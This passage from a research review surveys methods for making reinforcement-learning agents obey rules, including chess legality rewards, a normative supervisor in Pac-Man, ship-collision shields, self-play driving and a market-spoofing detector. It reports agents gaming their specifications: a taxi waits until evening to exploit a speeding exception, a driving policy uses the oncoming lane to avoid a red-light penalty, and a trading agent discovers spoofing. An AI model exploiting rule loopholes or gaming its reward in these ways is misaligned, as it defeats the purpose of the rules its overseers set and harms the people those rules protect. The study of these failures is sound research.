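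In an additional experiment, Frisoni and colleagues trained each expert by reinforcement learning with a reward for legality alone. For each position, the expert proposes eight moves, and a program scores each one:

- 1 if the move is legal;
- 0.5 − d if it is correctly written but illegal, where d is its distance in spelling from the nearest legal move, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- −1 if it is not correctly written.

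Suppose a knight can legally move to e6, written Ne6, but the expert writes Nf6. One of the three characters is wrong, so d is 0.33 and the reward is about 0.17. This partial credit gives the expert some guidance even when none of its proposed moves is legal.

The training method, GRPO, adjusts each reward by subtracting the average reward for moves from the same position and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of the eight moves are legal, one is the near miss and one is badly written, the average is 0.65 and the adjusted rewards are about 0.5, −0.7 and −2.4. Training then makes the six legal moves more likely and the other two less likely. If all eight are legal, the adjusted rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the position. But if seven are badly written and the eighth is the near miss, training makes the near miss more likely, even though it is illegal.

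Every legal move earns the same reward, regardless of its quality, and winning earns nothing, so training involves no trade-off between following the rules and winning. Frisoni and colleagues chose not to reward strong play because doing so would push all ten experts towards the same moves and erase their styles.

Nine of the ten experts improved at making legal moves against Stockfish. They played these games without a list of legal moves, so the games test their legality without a checker. The improvement was far from complete. At the end of training, the experts' average rewards ranged from 0.006 to 0.498. Since no reward is below −1, at least a quarter of the best expert's proposals were still illegal or badly written. The experts do better in games because they always play their most likely move there, whereas training also samples less likely ones.

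After training, all ten experts drew more often, by 0.8 to 8.1 percentage points, and eight won less often, by up to 6.8 points. Frisoni and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards caution. Since the reward doesn't distinguish good legal moves from bad ones, training may also have shifted the experts away from the grandmasters' choices and towards moves that were easy to play legally. Many individual changes are small compared with the variation between runs, but the rise in draws across all ten experts is hard to attribute to chance.

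### Allowing only legal moves

Constrained decoding is a form of masking for language models. While the model writes its move, a rule-checking program allows only text that forms a legal move. Frisoni and colleagues compared constrained decoding with the legality reward on their five best experts and on Mixture of Masters, a model that combines those five and selects among them during the game. The table gives scores out of 100, with a full point for a win and half a point for a draw.

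| Model | Neither method | Legality reward | Constrained decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five experts | 64.1 | 63.6 | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| Mixture of Masters | 69.7 | 69.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |

Constrained decoding added 11 to 15 points for each expert, while the legality reward alone slightly lowered the average. With constrained decoding, the experts won more often and drew less often. The fall in draws is puzzling, because blocking illegal moves should affect only games that the model would otherwise have forfeited.

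Frisoni and colleagues call the methods complementary because the reward makes the model more likely to play legally and constrained decoding removes the remaining violations. The combination gave the best score for four of the five experts and for Mixture of Masters, but the reward added only about half a point to constrained decoding alone, much less than the experts' scores varied between runs. Constrained decoding also helped the experts just as much after the reward training (13.9 points) as before it (13.0 points). If the training had removed most of the illegal moves that lowered the scores, constrained decoding should have added less afterward.

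The argument for learned legality is stronger when no list of legal moves is available during play. Kaggle's Game Arena, a competition for AI models, provides no such list in chess, and a model that fails to produce a legal move in four attempts forfeits the game. Constrained decoding isn't an option there, so any improvement from training is useful. When a correct checker is available during play, these results support using it.

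### What games leave out of the law

The game experiments show that a network can learn a precise rule from examples alone and apply it to new situations. They also show that this can fail when the examples come only from people pursuing a goal. Both findings probably apply to simple regulations such as a one-way system.

The legal moves of chess and Othello are unusually easy to learn from play. The rules stay the same from one game to the next, and the list of earlier moves is enough to determine whether the next one is legal. Real laws change, and whether an act is legal can depend on intentions or unrecorded events. Players in these experiments also gain nothing from an illegal move.

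Records of human conduct are also a less reliable guide to what is legal than game transcripts. Every move in the Othello data is legal, and in the random games every legal move has some chance of appearing, so a move that never appears in a given position is probably illegal. The logs of human couriers will include some trips the wrong way down Mill Lane, so a delivery robot that learned from them could treat the violation as normal. The logs may also leave out slow but lawful streets, which risks the same over-restriction as in Scheutz and Little's supermarket. The robot would need verdicts from the traffic office to distinguish legal trips from common ones.

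## Experiments with one norm checker used as filter and as teacher

A checker for chess only has to work out which moves the rules allow. Norms for drivers or officials are harder to check because they have exceptions, can conflict, and sometimes apply only after someone has broken another norm. Emery Neufeld of TU Wien and colleagues built a checker for such norms and tested it in two roles. As a filter, it removes forbidden actions while the agent acts. As a teacher, it reports violations during training, and the agent is penalised for each one. Both roles use the same norms and checker, so any difference in the results comes from how the checker's output is used. In this section, "legal" means permitted by norms that researchers wrote for a game or a simulated town.

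### How the checker reaches a verdict

The checker, called the normative supervisor, first appeared in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues. Its norms are written in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and "defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a red traffic light. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. For a program to treat the permission as an exception to the prohibition, someone must add a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. The program also needs a definition of "safe", such as a rule that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. These "counts as" rules connect the abstract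 terms of a norm to things the agent can detect.

A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, then applies the norms to the facts of the current situation. It classifies an action as forbidden if an applicable rule forbids it and no exception or stronger rule overrides that rule.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, earning 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and losing 1 point per step. Two ghosts wander the maze at random and can kill it. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each. The norm makes Pac-Man "vegan" by forbidding it to eat ghosts. Unlike an illegal move in chess, a violation here takes effect and earns a large reward. The highest possible score is 2,170, but only 1,370 for a vegan Pac-Man.

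Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in row 5. Pac-Man's policy has learned that ghosts are valuable, so it favours going north. Before it can choose, the supervisor translates the positions into facts. One rule says that a ghost within one cell of Pac-Man's next position, here row 4, is in range. Another rule says:

ghost scared, ghost in range to the north, eating ghosts forbidden ⇒ moving north forbidden.

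All three conditions hold, so the prover concludes that moving north is forbidden. The supervisor removes that move, and the policy picks the best remaining one. The supervisor is somewhat over-restrictive by design, because it treats any move that could end in eating a ghost as a violation, even though the ghost might have moved away.

### What to do after breaking a rule

Sometimes every available move is forbidden, usually because Pac-Man is caught between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then looks for the least bad move. For each one, it supposes that the move is obligatory, lets the prover work through the rules again, and computes

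score = rules applied − rules defeated.

The policy chooses among the moves with the highest score.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses this fallback to handle a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when someone breaks another obligation. For example, a driver must not hit a parked car, but one who does must leave a note. The researchers added a similar norm to the game, which says that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still.

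They applied it to a position from one of their test games. One scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man and the other is just around a corner to the northwest. Moving east, moving west and stopping could all lead to Pac-Man eating a ghost. Under the vegan norm alone, each move defeats one rule and scores −1, so the policy may choose any of them. With the extra norm, moving east or west defeats both rules and scores −2. Stopping defeats the vegan norm but follows the other, so it scores 0, and the supervisor recommends it.

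The score depends on how the designer writes the norms, since a duty split into three rules counts three times. It also treats all rules as equally serious. That hardly matters in Pac-Man, but a count of violations would not be enough for a vehicle that has to choose between crossing a solid line and hitting a cyclist.

Temporal logic, which many shields use, cannot express this kind of norm as it is meant. A designer might write "always: do not eat a ghost" and "always: if you eat a ghost, stand still". Any game that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, because Pac-Man never eats a ghost in it, so the second formula adds no requirement. If Pac-Man does eat a ghost, the game fails the specification whether or not he stands still. Neufeld and colleagues argue more generally that temporal logic cannot express an obligation that arises from a violation and compensates for it.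 A designer could check the two formulas separately and rank the results, but the ranking would not be part of the logic.

Exceptions are a lesser problem. A programmer can rewrite "do not proceed at a red light" to allow the right turn, but must find and revise every formula that a new permission affects. Neufeld warns that people make mistakes in such translations. In defeasible logic, the programmer can instead add the permission as another rule.

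### The supervisor as a filter

Neufeld and colleagues trained a "hungry" policy that eats ghosts, then had it play 1,000 games under each of several sets of norms. It did not need retraining because the supervisor only removes options from the policy's list.

| Norms enforced by the filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1,740 |
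| No eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| No eating blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 blue, 790 orange |
| No eating ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

Enforcing the vegan norm removed nearly all violations without reducing wins. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a vegan Pac-Man has no legal move only when it is trapped between two scared ghosts or by one in a dead end. Their first paper reported no violations for the hungry policy under this norm, but that test lasted only 100 games.

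The last row of the table shows how a filter can affect a policy that doesn't account for it. Under the stricter norm, the policy kept choosing moves onto the power pellets, although Pac-Man can win without eating any. When the supervisor removed that move, the policy's second choice was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost caught him. When the researchers instead declared whole regions around the power pellets off limits, Pac-Man won no games, because some of the food was in those regions.

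In the vegan games, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 97, to reach its conclusions on a laptop. Finding the least bad move took about 46 milliseconds. These times are short for a game, but the rule set was also small, seldom more than 50 rules, and a filter adds these delays for as long as the agent runs.

### The supervisor as a teacher

In Neufeld's later paper, the supervisor evaluates the action the agent has just chosen. If the prover can show that the action was forbidden, the agent receives a punishment. Otherwise it receives zero. The agent keeps this signal separate from its game score. For each action, it learns to forecast both the points it can expect (Q_x) and the punishments it can expect (Q_N).

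Neufeld tried two ways of combining them. One adds them up with a weight w and picks the action with the highest total:

Q_x(s, a) + w · Q_N(s, a).

The other gives the norms strict priority. It keeps only the actions with the lowest expected punishment, then picks from these the one with the highest expected score.

The first experiment used a version of the game with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. The agents trained for 9,000 games. The two ways of combining the forecasts led to the same policy in this experiment, so the table gives one figure for both. The second experiment used the larger maze with two ghosts and only the weighted method. Each test lasted 1,000 games.

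| Use of the supervisor | Small grid: won | Small grid: score | Small grid: ghosts eaten | Large maze: won | Large maze: score | Large maze: ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 442 | 851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Teacher only | 82.0% | 434 | 142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 1 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

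The agents in the third row played with the checker off. Teaching still reduced violations by 83% on the small grid and 98% in the large maze, even though every ghost was worth 200 points.

The filter-only agent on the small grid broke no rules but played badly. Neufeld compares it to a vehicle that finds out that a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back. An agent that had learned about the prohibition would have chosen another route from the start.

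However, the taught agents had not fully learned the norm. Adding the filter cut their violations on the small grid from 142 to 1. A filter can prevent a violation only where a legal move exists, so most of the 142 were probably avoidable at the last moment. Neufeld concludes that teaching works better than filtering in the large maze, but a difference between 34 and 43 ghosts could easily be chance. The drop from 43 to 21 when the filtered agent had also been taught is better evidence that teaching helps. The results support using both methods. The filter can't do anything once Pac-Man is trapped, but a taught agent can learn to stay out of places where that happens.

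Neufeld gives no running times for teaching. If a game on the small grid lasts 30 moves and each verdict takes 1.1 milliseconds, the prover adds about five minutes in total to training, after which the agent can run without it.

Neither experiment shows whether the norm would carry over to unfamiliar places. Each agent played in the maze it had trained in, and only the ghosts' random movements varied. On the small grid, the agent stored its forecasts in a table with one entry per state, so it had no basis for a forecast in a state it had never visited. In the large maze, the forecasts depended on general features, such as the number of ghosts one step away. These features would also make sense in a different maze, but Neufeld did not test the agent in one.

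### Does the size of the punishment matter?

Neufeld claims that teaching works regardless of how large the punishment is. The proof is that multiplying every punishment by ten multiplies each policy's total punishment by ten, so the same policy still has the smallest total. This is correct, but it leaves out what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

The delivery robot gains 6 points by driving the wrong way down Mill Lane. Under the weighted method, it obeys only if the weight w is greater than 6 with a punishment of 1, or greater than 0.6 with a punishment of 10. When the bridge closes and the gain rises to 16, these thresholds rise to 16 and 1.6. Whether the robot obeys depends only on the product of weight and punishment, which is the penalty c in the deterrence calculation. Neufeld relies on an earlier result that a suitable weight exists, and on an algorithm for finding it. The designer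 no longer has to choose the size of the punishment, but someone still has to choose the weight.

The claim holds for the method that gives the norms strict priority, because there the agent never trades points against violations. Suppose again that the checker punishes a share q of violations and wrongly punishes a share f of lawful trips. The condition for deterrence, (q − f)c > g, reduces to

q > f.

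Neither the penalty c nor the gain g appears in it. The robot stays out of Mill Lane after the bridge closes if its forecast of punishments is accurate. But if the traffic office never checks a street, q is zero there and the robot will treat it as unrestricted.

Strict priority has its own drawback. In the large maze, where forecasts are only approximate, Pac-Man stayed at its starting point because moving anywhere carried some risk of eating a ghost, and no number of points could outweigh that risk.

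All of Neufeld's experiments used a punishment of 1, so only the proof supports the claim about the punishment's size, and it assumes that all violations are alike. Suppose a courier must deliver a parcel today and, if it doesn't, must phone the customer. It can deliver, phone or wait, but only one at a time. The duty to deliver rules out both phoning and waiting, so the teacher punishes them equally, and the courier never learns that it should at least phone. Neufeld acknowledges the problem and suggests grading punishments by how much of the norm system an action violates, which would make their relative sizes matter a great deal.

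### When the norms change

A filter applies a new norm as soon as someone adds it, whereas a taught agent has to be retrained and may not be able to learn the norm at all. Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The filtered agent, whose policy had never been trained on either norm, ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The taught agent, trained with the permission in force, ate only 18 blue ghosts. It avoided both kinds because the features it used to describe the maze counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colour. When Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

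The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues has the same limits. It works through the reward, so the agent must be retrained when the norms change. Their party robot also could not learn a precise rule about age unless it could detect age.

Restraining bolts allow graded violations because the designer can write each norm as a separate specification with its own reward. One bolt could take 10 points from Pac-Man for eating a ghost, and another could take 5 more if it was moving at the time. The numbers are hard to choose, since three breaches of a minor norm at 5 points each would outweigh one breach of a major norm at 10. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan propose treating each norm as a separate objective, ranking the norms, and using an algorithm to select the weights. If the norms don't conflict, some policy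 obeys all of them, and large enough weights make such a policy the best one for the agent. If they do conflict, the ranking determines which one the agent breaks. Such guarantees apply only to the environment in which the agent learns.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

The supervisor's design assumes that one person writes all the norms and their exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, describes a system in which several parties argue about whether a norm applies.

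In one example, an autonomous taxi stops on the road to pick up a customer, which the norm forbids. A model of the taxi company's views supplies the argument that taxis are exempt. A model of the police's views supplies the counterargument that there is a car park nearby, which defeats the exemption, so the norm applies again. A program works out which arguments survive and sends the taxi a violation signal of −1. This calculation took about 6 milliseconds with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks between them. The models of the parties are needed only for training, so the vehicle does not have to store the company's or the police's reasoning.

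Like Neufeld's agent, the taxi learns separate forecasts of reward and violations and gives the norms strict priority over reward. Alcaraz keeps the two forecasts separate because a large enough reward would otherwise outweigh any fixed penalty, as in the deterrence calculation.

Alcaraz tested the taxi on a 10-by-10 grid with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took 2 million steps, or about ten minutes. The trained taxi earned 77 points, and the best possible score without violations was 79. In a variant where the taxi lost no points for waiting without a passenger, it earned the maximum of 140.5 without a violation. The taxi also complied when a simulated operator sometimes cancelled its exemption from the speed limit, but it had practised this in training. All these results come from the grid where the taxi had trained.

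A tolerance margin relaxes strict priority so that the agent does not reject a good action over a negligible difference in expected violations. The margin has to be small. When Alcaraz set it to one whole violation, the taxi took a shortcut across the pavement.

In another part of the pipeline, a program extracts the exceptions to a norm from records of past decisions. On six standard data sets, including medical diagnoses and votes in the US Congress, it correctly classified an average of 91.5% of unseen records. This test measures how well the program learns categories, but none of the data sets records an agent following or breaking a norm.

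The taxi with the perfect score of 140.5 exploited an exception in the norms. It was allowed to speed in the evening if it had a passenger, on the assumption that it would be running late, so it waited until evening to collect its passenger and then drove fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the Covid-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. Counting violations can't reveal this behaviour because the taxi broke no rule.

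Neufeld and colleagues may have seen a milder form of this. They tried a norm that forbade Pac-Man to eat ghosts but allowed it to eat any ghost after its first violation. In 1,000 games Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts, 55 of them in violation of the norm. Under the plain vegan norm it ate 43, all of them violations. The researchers suggest that the extra rewards led Pac-Man into more traps. However, most of the increase came from the 42 ghosts it could now eat legally, and the rise from 43 to 55 violations could be chance.

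Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent also learn how likely each action is to trigger an exception. An agent that chose an action making the exception more likely than necessary counts as responsible, and should behave as though the norm still applied. This would stop a tram from waiting at a stop for extra passengers and then using the delay as an excuse to speed. It could also be too strict, since a tram might be late because it served an unusually busy stop. One version therefore excuses an agent that triggered the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal. The designer then has to list these goals, which brings back some of the work that learning was meant to save.

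### Norms from demonstrations and sanctions

All of these systems need someone to write the norms down. Noothigattu and colleagues had earlier trained a vegan Pac-Man without written norms, in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). Their agent inferred the constraint from demonstrations of vegan play, and another component chose at each move between following the demonstrations and pursuing points. According to Neufeld and colleagues, this agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, with an average score of 1,268.5. The filtered hungry agent ate 0.043 and scored 1,210 in the same maze. Three ghosts in 100 games are too few to say which agent complies better. The comparison suggests that demonstrations can be enough for a simple prohibition, but it covers only one maze and one rule. The filter can also report which norm ruled out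 a move, while the inferred constraint comes without a reason.

Scheutz and Little, whose supermarket learner treated unobserved actions as forbidden, have also compared norms left implicit in a learned policy with explicit norms that people can read. According to Alcaraz, their method first infers from observed behaviour what an agent ought to do in each state, then uses labels on the states to form more general obligations. Alcaraz objects that the method cannot distinguish norms from convenience. If everyone in the data takes the lift to the tenth floor, it may conclude that using the stairs is forbidden. It also assumes that nobody in the data broke the rules. Without meaningful labels, it produces a list of obligations to go from one numbered state to another, which would not apply anywhere else. Alcaraz mentions no test in unfamiliar situations.

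Agents can also learn norms from being punished by other agents. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) trained groups of agents to gather berries, one kind of which was poisonous and forbidden, and let the agents punish those who ate it. When the rules also forbade a harmless kind of berry, the groups learned to enforce and obey the rule about poison more effectively. The extra rule gave the agents more violations to punish, and so more practice at enforcement. The experiment tested how agents learn the rules in force during training, so it does not show that they would obey a new one.

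## Simulated roads, seas, markets and courts

Neufeld and Alcaraz wrote norms to suit their mazes and grids, but other researchers have encoded parts of existing regulations for ships, drivers, traders and litigants. In this section, "legal" means allowed by a state's law as the simulator encodes it. Agents often gain by breaking these rules. Some of the experiments also test agents in situations they did not meet in training.

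### Giving way at sea

The international collision regulations, or COLREGS, set out the duties of two ships that are on course to collide. If they meet head-on, both must turn right. If their courses cross, one must give way while the other, the stand-on ship, keeps its course and speed. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, translated these duties into temporal logic, where G means "at all times", F "at some time" and U "until". Their rule for the stand-on ship is

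G(keep ⇒ (no turning U not keep)).

A ship with a duty to keep its course must not turn until that duty ends. The rule for giving way at a crossing adds time limits in seconds. Slightly simplified, it is

G(crossing ⇒ F[0, 130](clear turn) and F[60, 200](no collision risk)).

The ship must make a clear turn within 130 seconds, and the risk of collision must be gone at some time between 60 and 200 seconds. Krasowski and Althoff chose these limits themselves. They also set 20 degrees as the smallest turn that another ship would recognise as giving way.

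A program checks the agent's options as it sails. When the agent has to give way, the program simulates each sufficiently large turn for 40 seconds. If a risk of collision remains, it extends the manoeuvre in further 40-second segments, up to 200 seconds in all. The agent can choose only turns that begin a verified manoeuvre. An emergency controller takes over the steering if the other ship could reach the agent's path within 180 seconds by moving in any way its speed and acceleration allow.

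Krasowski and Althoff trained three kinds of agent, ten of each, on 1,400 invented encounters between ships. The first kind lost points for collisions but had no other information about the rules. The second also lost points according to a formula based on the other ship's distance, angle and speed, a common method in earlier research. The third had the same penalty as the second and a mask that let it choose only verified actions.

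The tests used another 600 invented encounters and 49 real ones from tracking data recorded off the US coast in January 2019. In the real encounters, the agent replaced one of the ships. Agents trained without the mask took each test with and without it.

| Training | Mask in test | Invented: reached goal | Invented: collisions | Invented: violations per trip | Recorded: reached goal | Recorded: collisions | Recorded: violations per trip |
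|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule information | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Rule penalty | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| No rule information | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule penalty | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule penalty and mask | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

The penalty reduced violations by about 15% in the invented encounters and not at all in the recorded ones. The counts overstate the number of separate offences, because a stand-on ship adds another violation for each 10-second step in which it fails to hold its course. Even so, agents with the penalty broke the rules regularly.

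This is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks, because the penalty's formula and the mask's formal rules define violations differently. An agent penalised whenever the formal checker found a violation might have done better, but Krasowski and Althoff did not train one.

In the invented encounters, switching on the mask only after training roughly halved the success rate. As with Neufeld's filtered Pac-Man, a policy that has never trained with the filter can end up in states it has hardly explored. In the recorded encounters, which were easier, adding the mask afterwards lowered the success rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points, and training with it brought no clear advantage. A designer may therefore be able to add a checker to a finished policy if the checker will seldom intervene. Krasowski and Althoff never tested the masked agents without their mask, so the perfect record doesn't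 show whether these agents had learned the rules.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

The same ships can show how Krasowski and colleagues' three kinds of constraint layer would treat one choice. Suppose two ships meet head-on and the agent's policy favours sailing straight on. The agent can turn right at three rates, which change its heading by about 14, 28 or 41 degrees in 40 seconds. The smallest turn falls short of the 20-degree requirement. Suppose both larger turns avoid a collision.

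Suppose the rules permit a ship only two actions, a 28-degree turn and a 41-degree turn. A mask removes all other actions, and the policy chooses between these two. Projection carries out the permitted action closest to the agent's proposal, which here is the 28-degree turn. Replacement switches to a fallback, such as a controller that always makes the 41-degree turn.

If the verification is correct, masking, projection and replacement all keep the ship within the coded rule, so they can't be ranked by counting violations. Masking makes the most use of what the policy has learned, because the policy still compares all the permitted actions. Projection tends to do the least that the rule requires, which is a weakness if the designer set the 20-degree threshold too low. Replacement needs only one action known to be safe, but the agent's performance then depends on how good that action is.

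The choice also depends on how many actions the agent can take. Krasowski and Althoff gave their agent about 50 combinations of turning and acceleration, few enough to check during the voyage. A rudder that can take any angle has infinitely many settings, so a program can't check them one by one. For that case, they suggest computing a set of lawful states and projecting the agent's action into it.

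Their own system combines masking with replacement. A stand-on ship has only one permitted action, and in an emergency the controller steers instead of the agent. In the invented encounters, the controller steered for about 6% of time steps when agents had trained with the mask, and about 10% when the mask was added after training. Agents trained with the mask had apparently learned to avoid some emergencies.

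### Traffic rules in self-play

In self-play, a single policy drives every vehicle in a simulator and learns from meeting copies of itself. A leading example is Gigaflow, presented by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues in 2025. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow's single policy controls vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and learns without human demonstrations. Gigaflow's creators reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle crashed or left the road.

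That figure appears in a later attempt to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two policies on a detailed map of the city. Vehicles earned 0.25 points for each waypoint and lost points for colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. The size of most penalties varied by vehicle, so that the traffic included both careful and reckless drivers.

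For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set every penalty to its maximum and moved the policies to CARLA, a simulator with different maps and its own definitions of a violation. The table gives results on one of the three CARLA benchmarks they used. The driving score is out of 100.

| Policy | Driving score | Red-light violation rate | Stop-sign violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 93 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
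| Tartu, simpler network | 30 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Tartu, transformer | 29 | 2.20 | 0.73 |

Gigaflow trained on CARLA's maps, so its near-perfect record is weak evidence of how well it would drive on unfamiliar streets. The Tartu policies drove on unfamiliar streets, but their networks are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The unfamiliar streets, the smaller networks, or both could explain the gap in results. Sisask and colleagues learned more by watching recordings of the violations.

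They inspected 110 of the transformer's red-light violations and traced about 84% to a difference between the definition the policy learned in training and the one used in the test. In training, a vehicle lost points if it touched the stop line while the light was red. The CARLA test also counts a vehicle that has already crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

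In the other 16%, the vehicle passed the red light in the oncoming lane, because the coded stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction. At the test settings, the reward deducted 1 point for crossing the stop line on red, but only about 0.025 points per tenth of a second for facing the wrong way. The detour therefore lost fewer points than running the light if it took less than about four seconds. On a real road, the driver would have both run a red light and driven on the wrong side.

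Stop-sign violations carried no penalty, because the map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the vehicle had no one to yield to. In 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14% it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The penalty for collisions had evidently taught the policy most of what a stop sign is for, but not to stop when the road is empty.

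Training on more varied streets seems to reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 10 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 42.8% in simulated traffic, compared with 3.2% for policies trained on 10,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving lowered the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward can drive unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. Human examples may help with this too, though collision counts in simulated traffic would not show it.

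### A detector of market manipulation

Traffic violations are visible in a vehicle's movements, but spoofing depends on whether a trader meant to cancel an order when placing it. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) knows this intent during training because he wrote the spoofer himself. In a simulated stock market with 1,010 other trading programs, his spoofer places bids that it will later cancel to raise the price of shares it owns.

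Byrd divided every agent's orders into sequences of 20 and trained a neural network to recognise the spoofer's. On more than 500,000 test sequences, the network missed one case of spoofing and wrongly flagged 36 honest sequences. It used only two facts about each action: whether it placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or sell.

He then trained a reinforcement learner on profit alone, and it discovered spoofing without any example. To prevent this, Byrd used the detector's output Θ, a number between 0 and 1, in two ways. Reward shaping uses the detector as a teacher and reduces the reward r for a profitable sale:

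r′ = r · (1 − Θ).

Action reranking uses it as a soft filter. The agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to

exp(Q_a · (1 − Θ_a)),

where Q_a is the estimated long-term value of the action and Θ_a is what the detector's output would be if the agent took it next. Byrd also trained a restricted agent that could neither place bids below the market nor cancel orders, which makes spoofing impossible. The table gives average daily results. The last column shows what happened to traders that predict prices from the outstanding orders, which are the traders a spoofer deceives.

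| Agent | Detector output | Agent's profit | Order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted by hand | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Detector shapes reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Detector reranks actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The detector appears to work much better than the hand-written restriction, because the agent keeps useful actions and rarely spoofs. But the detector-guided agents earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent, and the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much. Honest bidding might explain this, but so might a form of manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd measured spoofing with the same detector that had guided the agents, and he acknowledges that his results depend on its accuracy. An independent detector could have shown which explanation was right.

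The shaped reward also leaves a strong incentive to spoof. A hand-written spoofing strategy earned $48,627 a day with an average detector output of 0.842, while an honest one earned $517. If the output at each sale equalled that average, the shaped reward for spoofing would still be about $7,700. The honest strategy would earn a higher shaped reward only if the output for spoofing exceeded 0.989. The method has one advantage over a fixed penalty. Its deduction grows with the profit, so a more profitable violation doesn't outgrow it the way the delivery robot's shortcut outgrew a penalty of 7.

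The reranking formula is flawed because multiplying by 1 − Θ moves every value towards zero, including negative ones. An action's value of −2 goes to −0.2 if the detector output is 0.9, so the agent becomes more likely to choose the action because it looks like spoofing. Subtracting a penalty from the value would avoid this.

### Asking a legal expert

Byrd could generate millions of labelled sequences, but a tax lawyer has time to judge only a few schemes. *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?* (Fratrič, Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose which schemes to ask about. An agent first searches for the most profitable conduct that the coded rules allow. A program makes small random changes to that conduct and asks the expert about some of the variants. It writes a general rule from the answers, adds the rule as a hard constraint, and lets the agent search again.

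Acceptable conduct scores 1 and unacceptable conduct scores −1. The program estimates an unlabelled variant's score by averaging the scores of similar labelled variants, giving more weight to the most similar. A variant halfway between an acceptable and an unacceptable one scores 0. The program favours questions about such variants because the answers provide the most information.

Fratrič and colleagues tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid with forbidden areas that the agent didn't know about. With five questions per round, the program covered most of the forbidden squares within three rounds. Routes through the squares it missed were no longer worthwhile for the agent, but they could become worthwhile again if the rewards changed, as they did when the bridge closed. The researchers had told the program to look for rectangles, and they report that it can fail if its questions happen to fall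 on uninformative squares.

Tax law would be much harder. Fratrič and colleagues describe the Double Irish–Dutch Sandwich, a scheme in which a multinational moves intellectual property to a subsidiary in Bermuda and routes royalties through Irish and Dutch companies. Their simplified version takes 11 steps. Adding a dummy company to the chain leaves the scheme intact, but adding one licence directly from the parent to its Portuguese subsidiary makes the arrangement compliant, because tax then falls due. Schemes that look almost identical can therefore differ in legality, and the researchers say their method's main weakness is that it relies on similarity.

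The scheme was also legal until 2015, so an expert who labelled it unacceptable before then would have been proposing a new law rather than applying existing law.

In this method, the program turns the expert's verdicts into a constraint that blocks the conduct, so the agent never learns the norm. A lawyer can read the constraint and reject it, which addresses one objection to checker-trained agents. Fratrič and colleagues include this review as a step, partly to catch constraints so broad that they block every route to the goal.

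### Litigation within the rules

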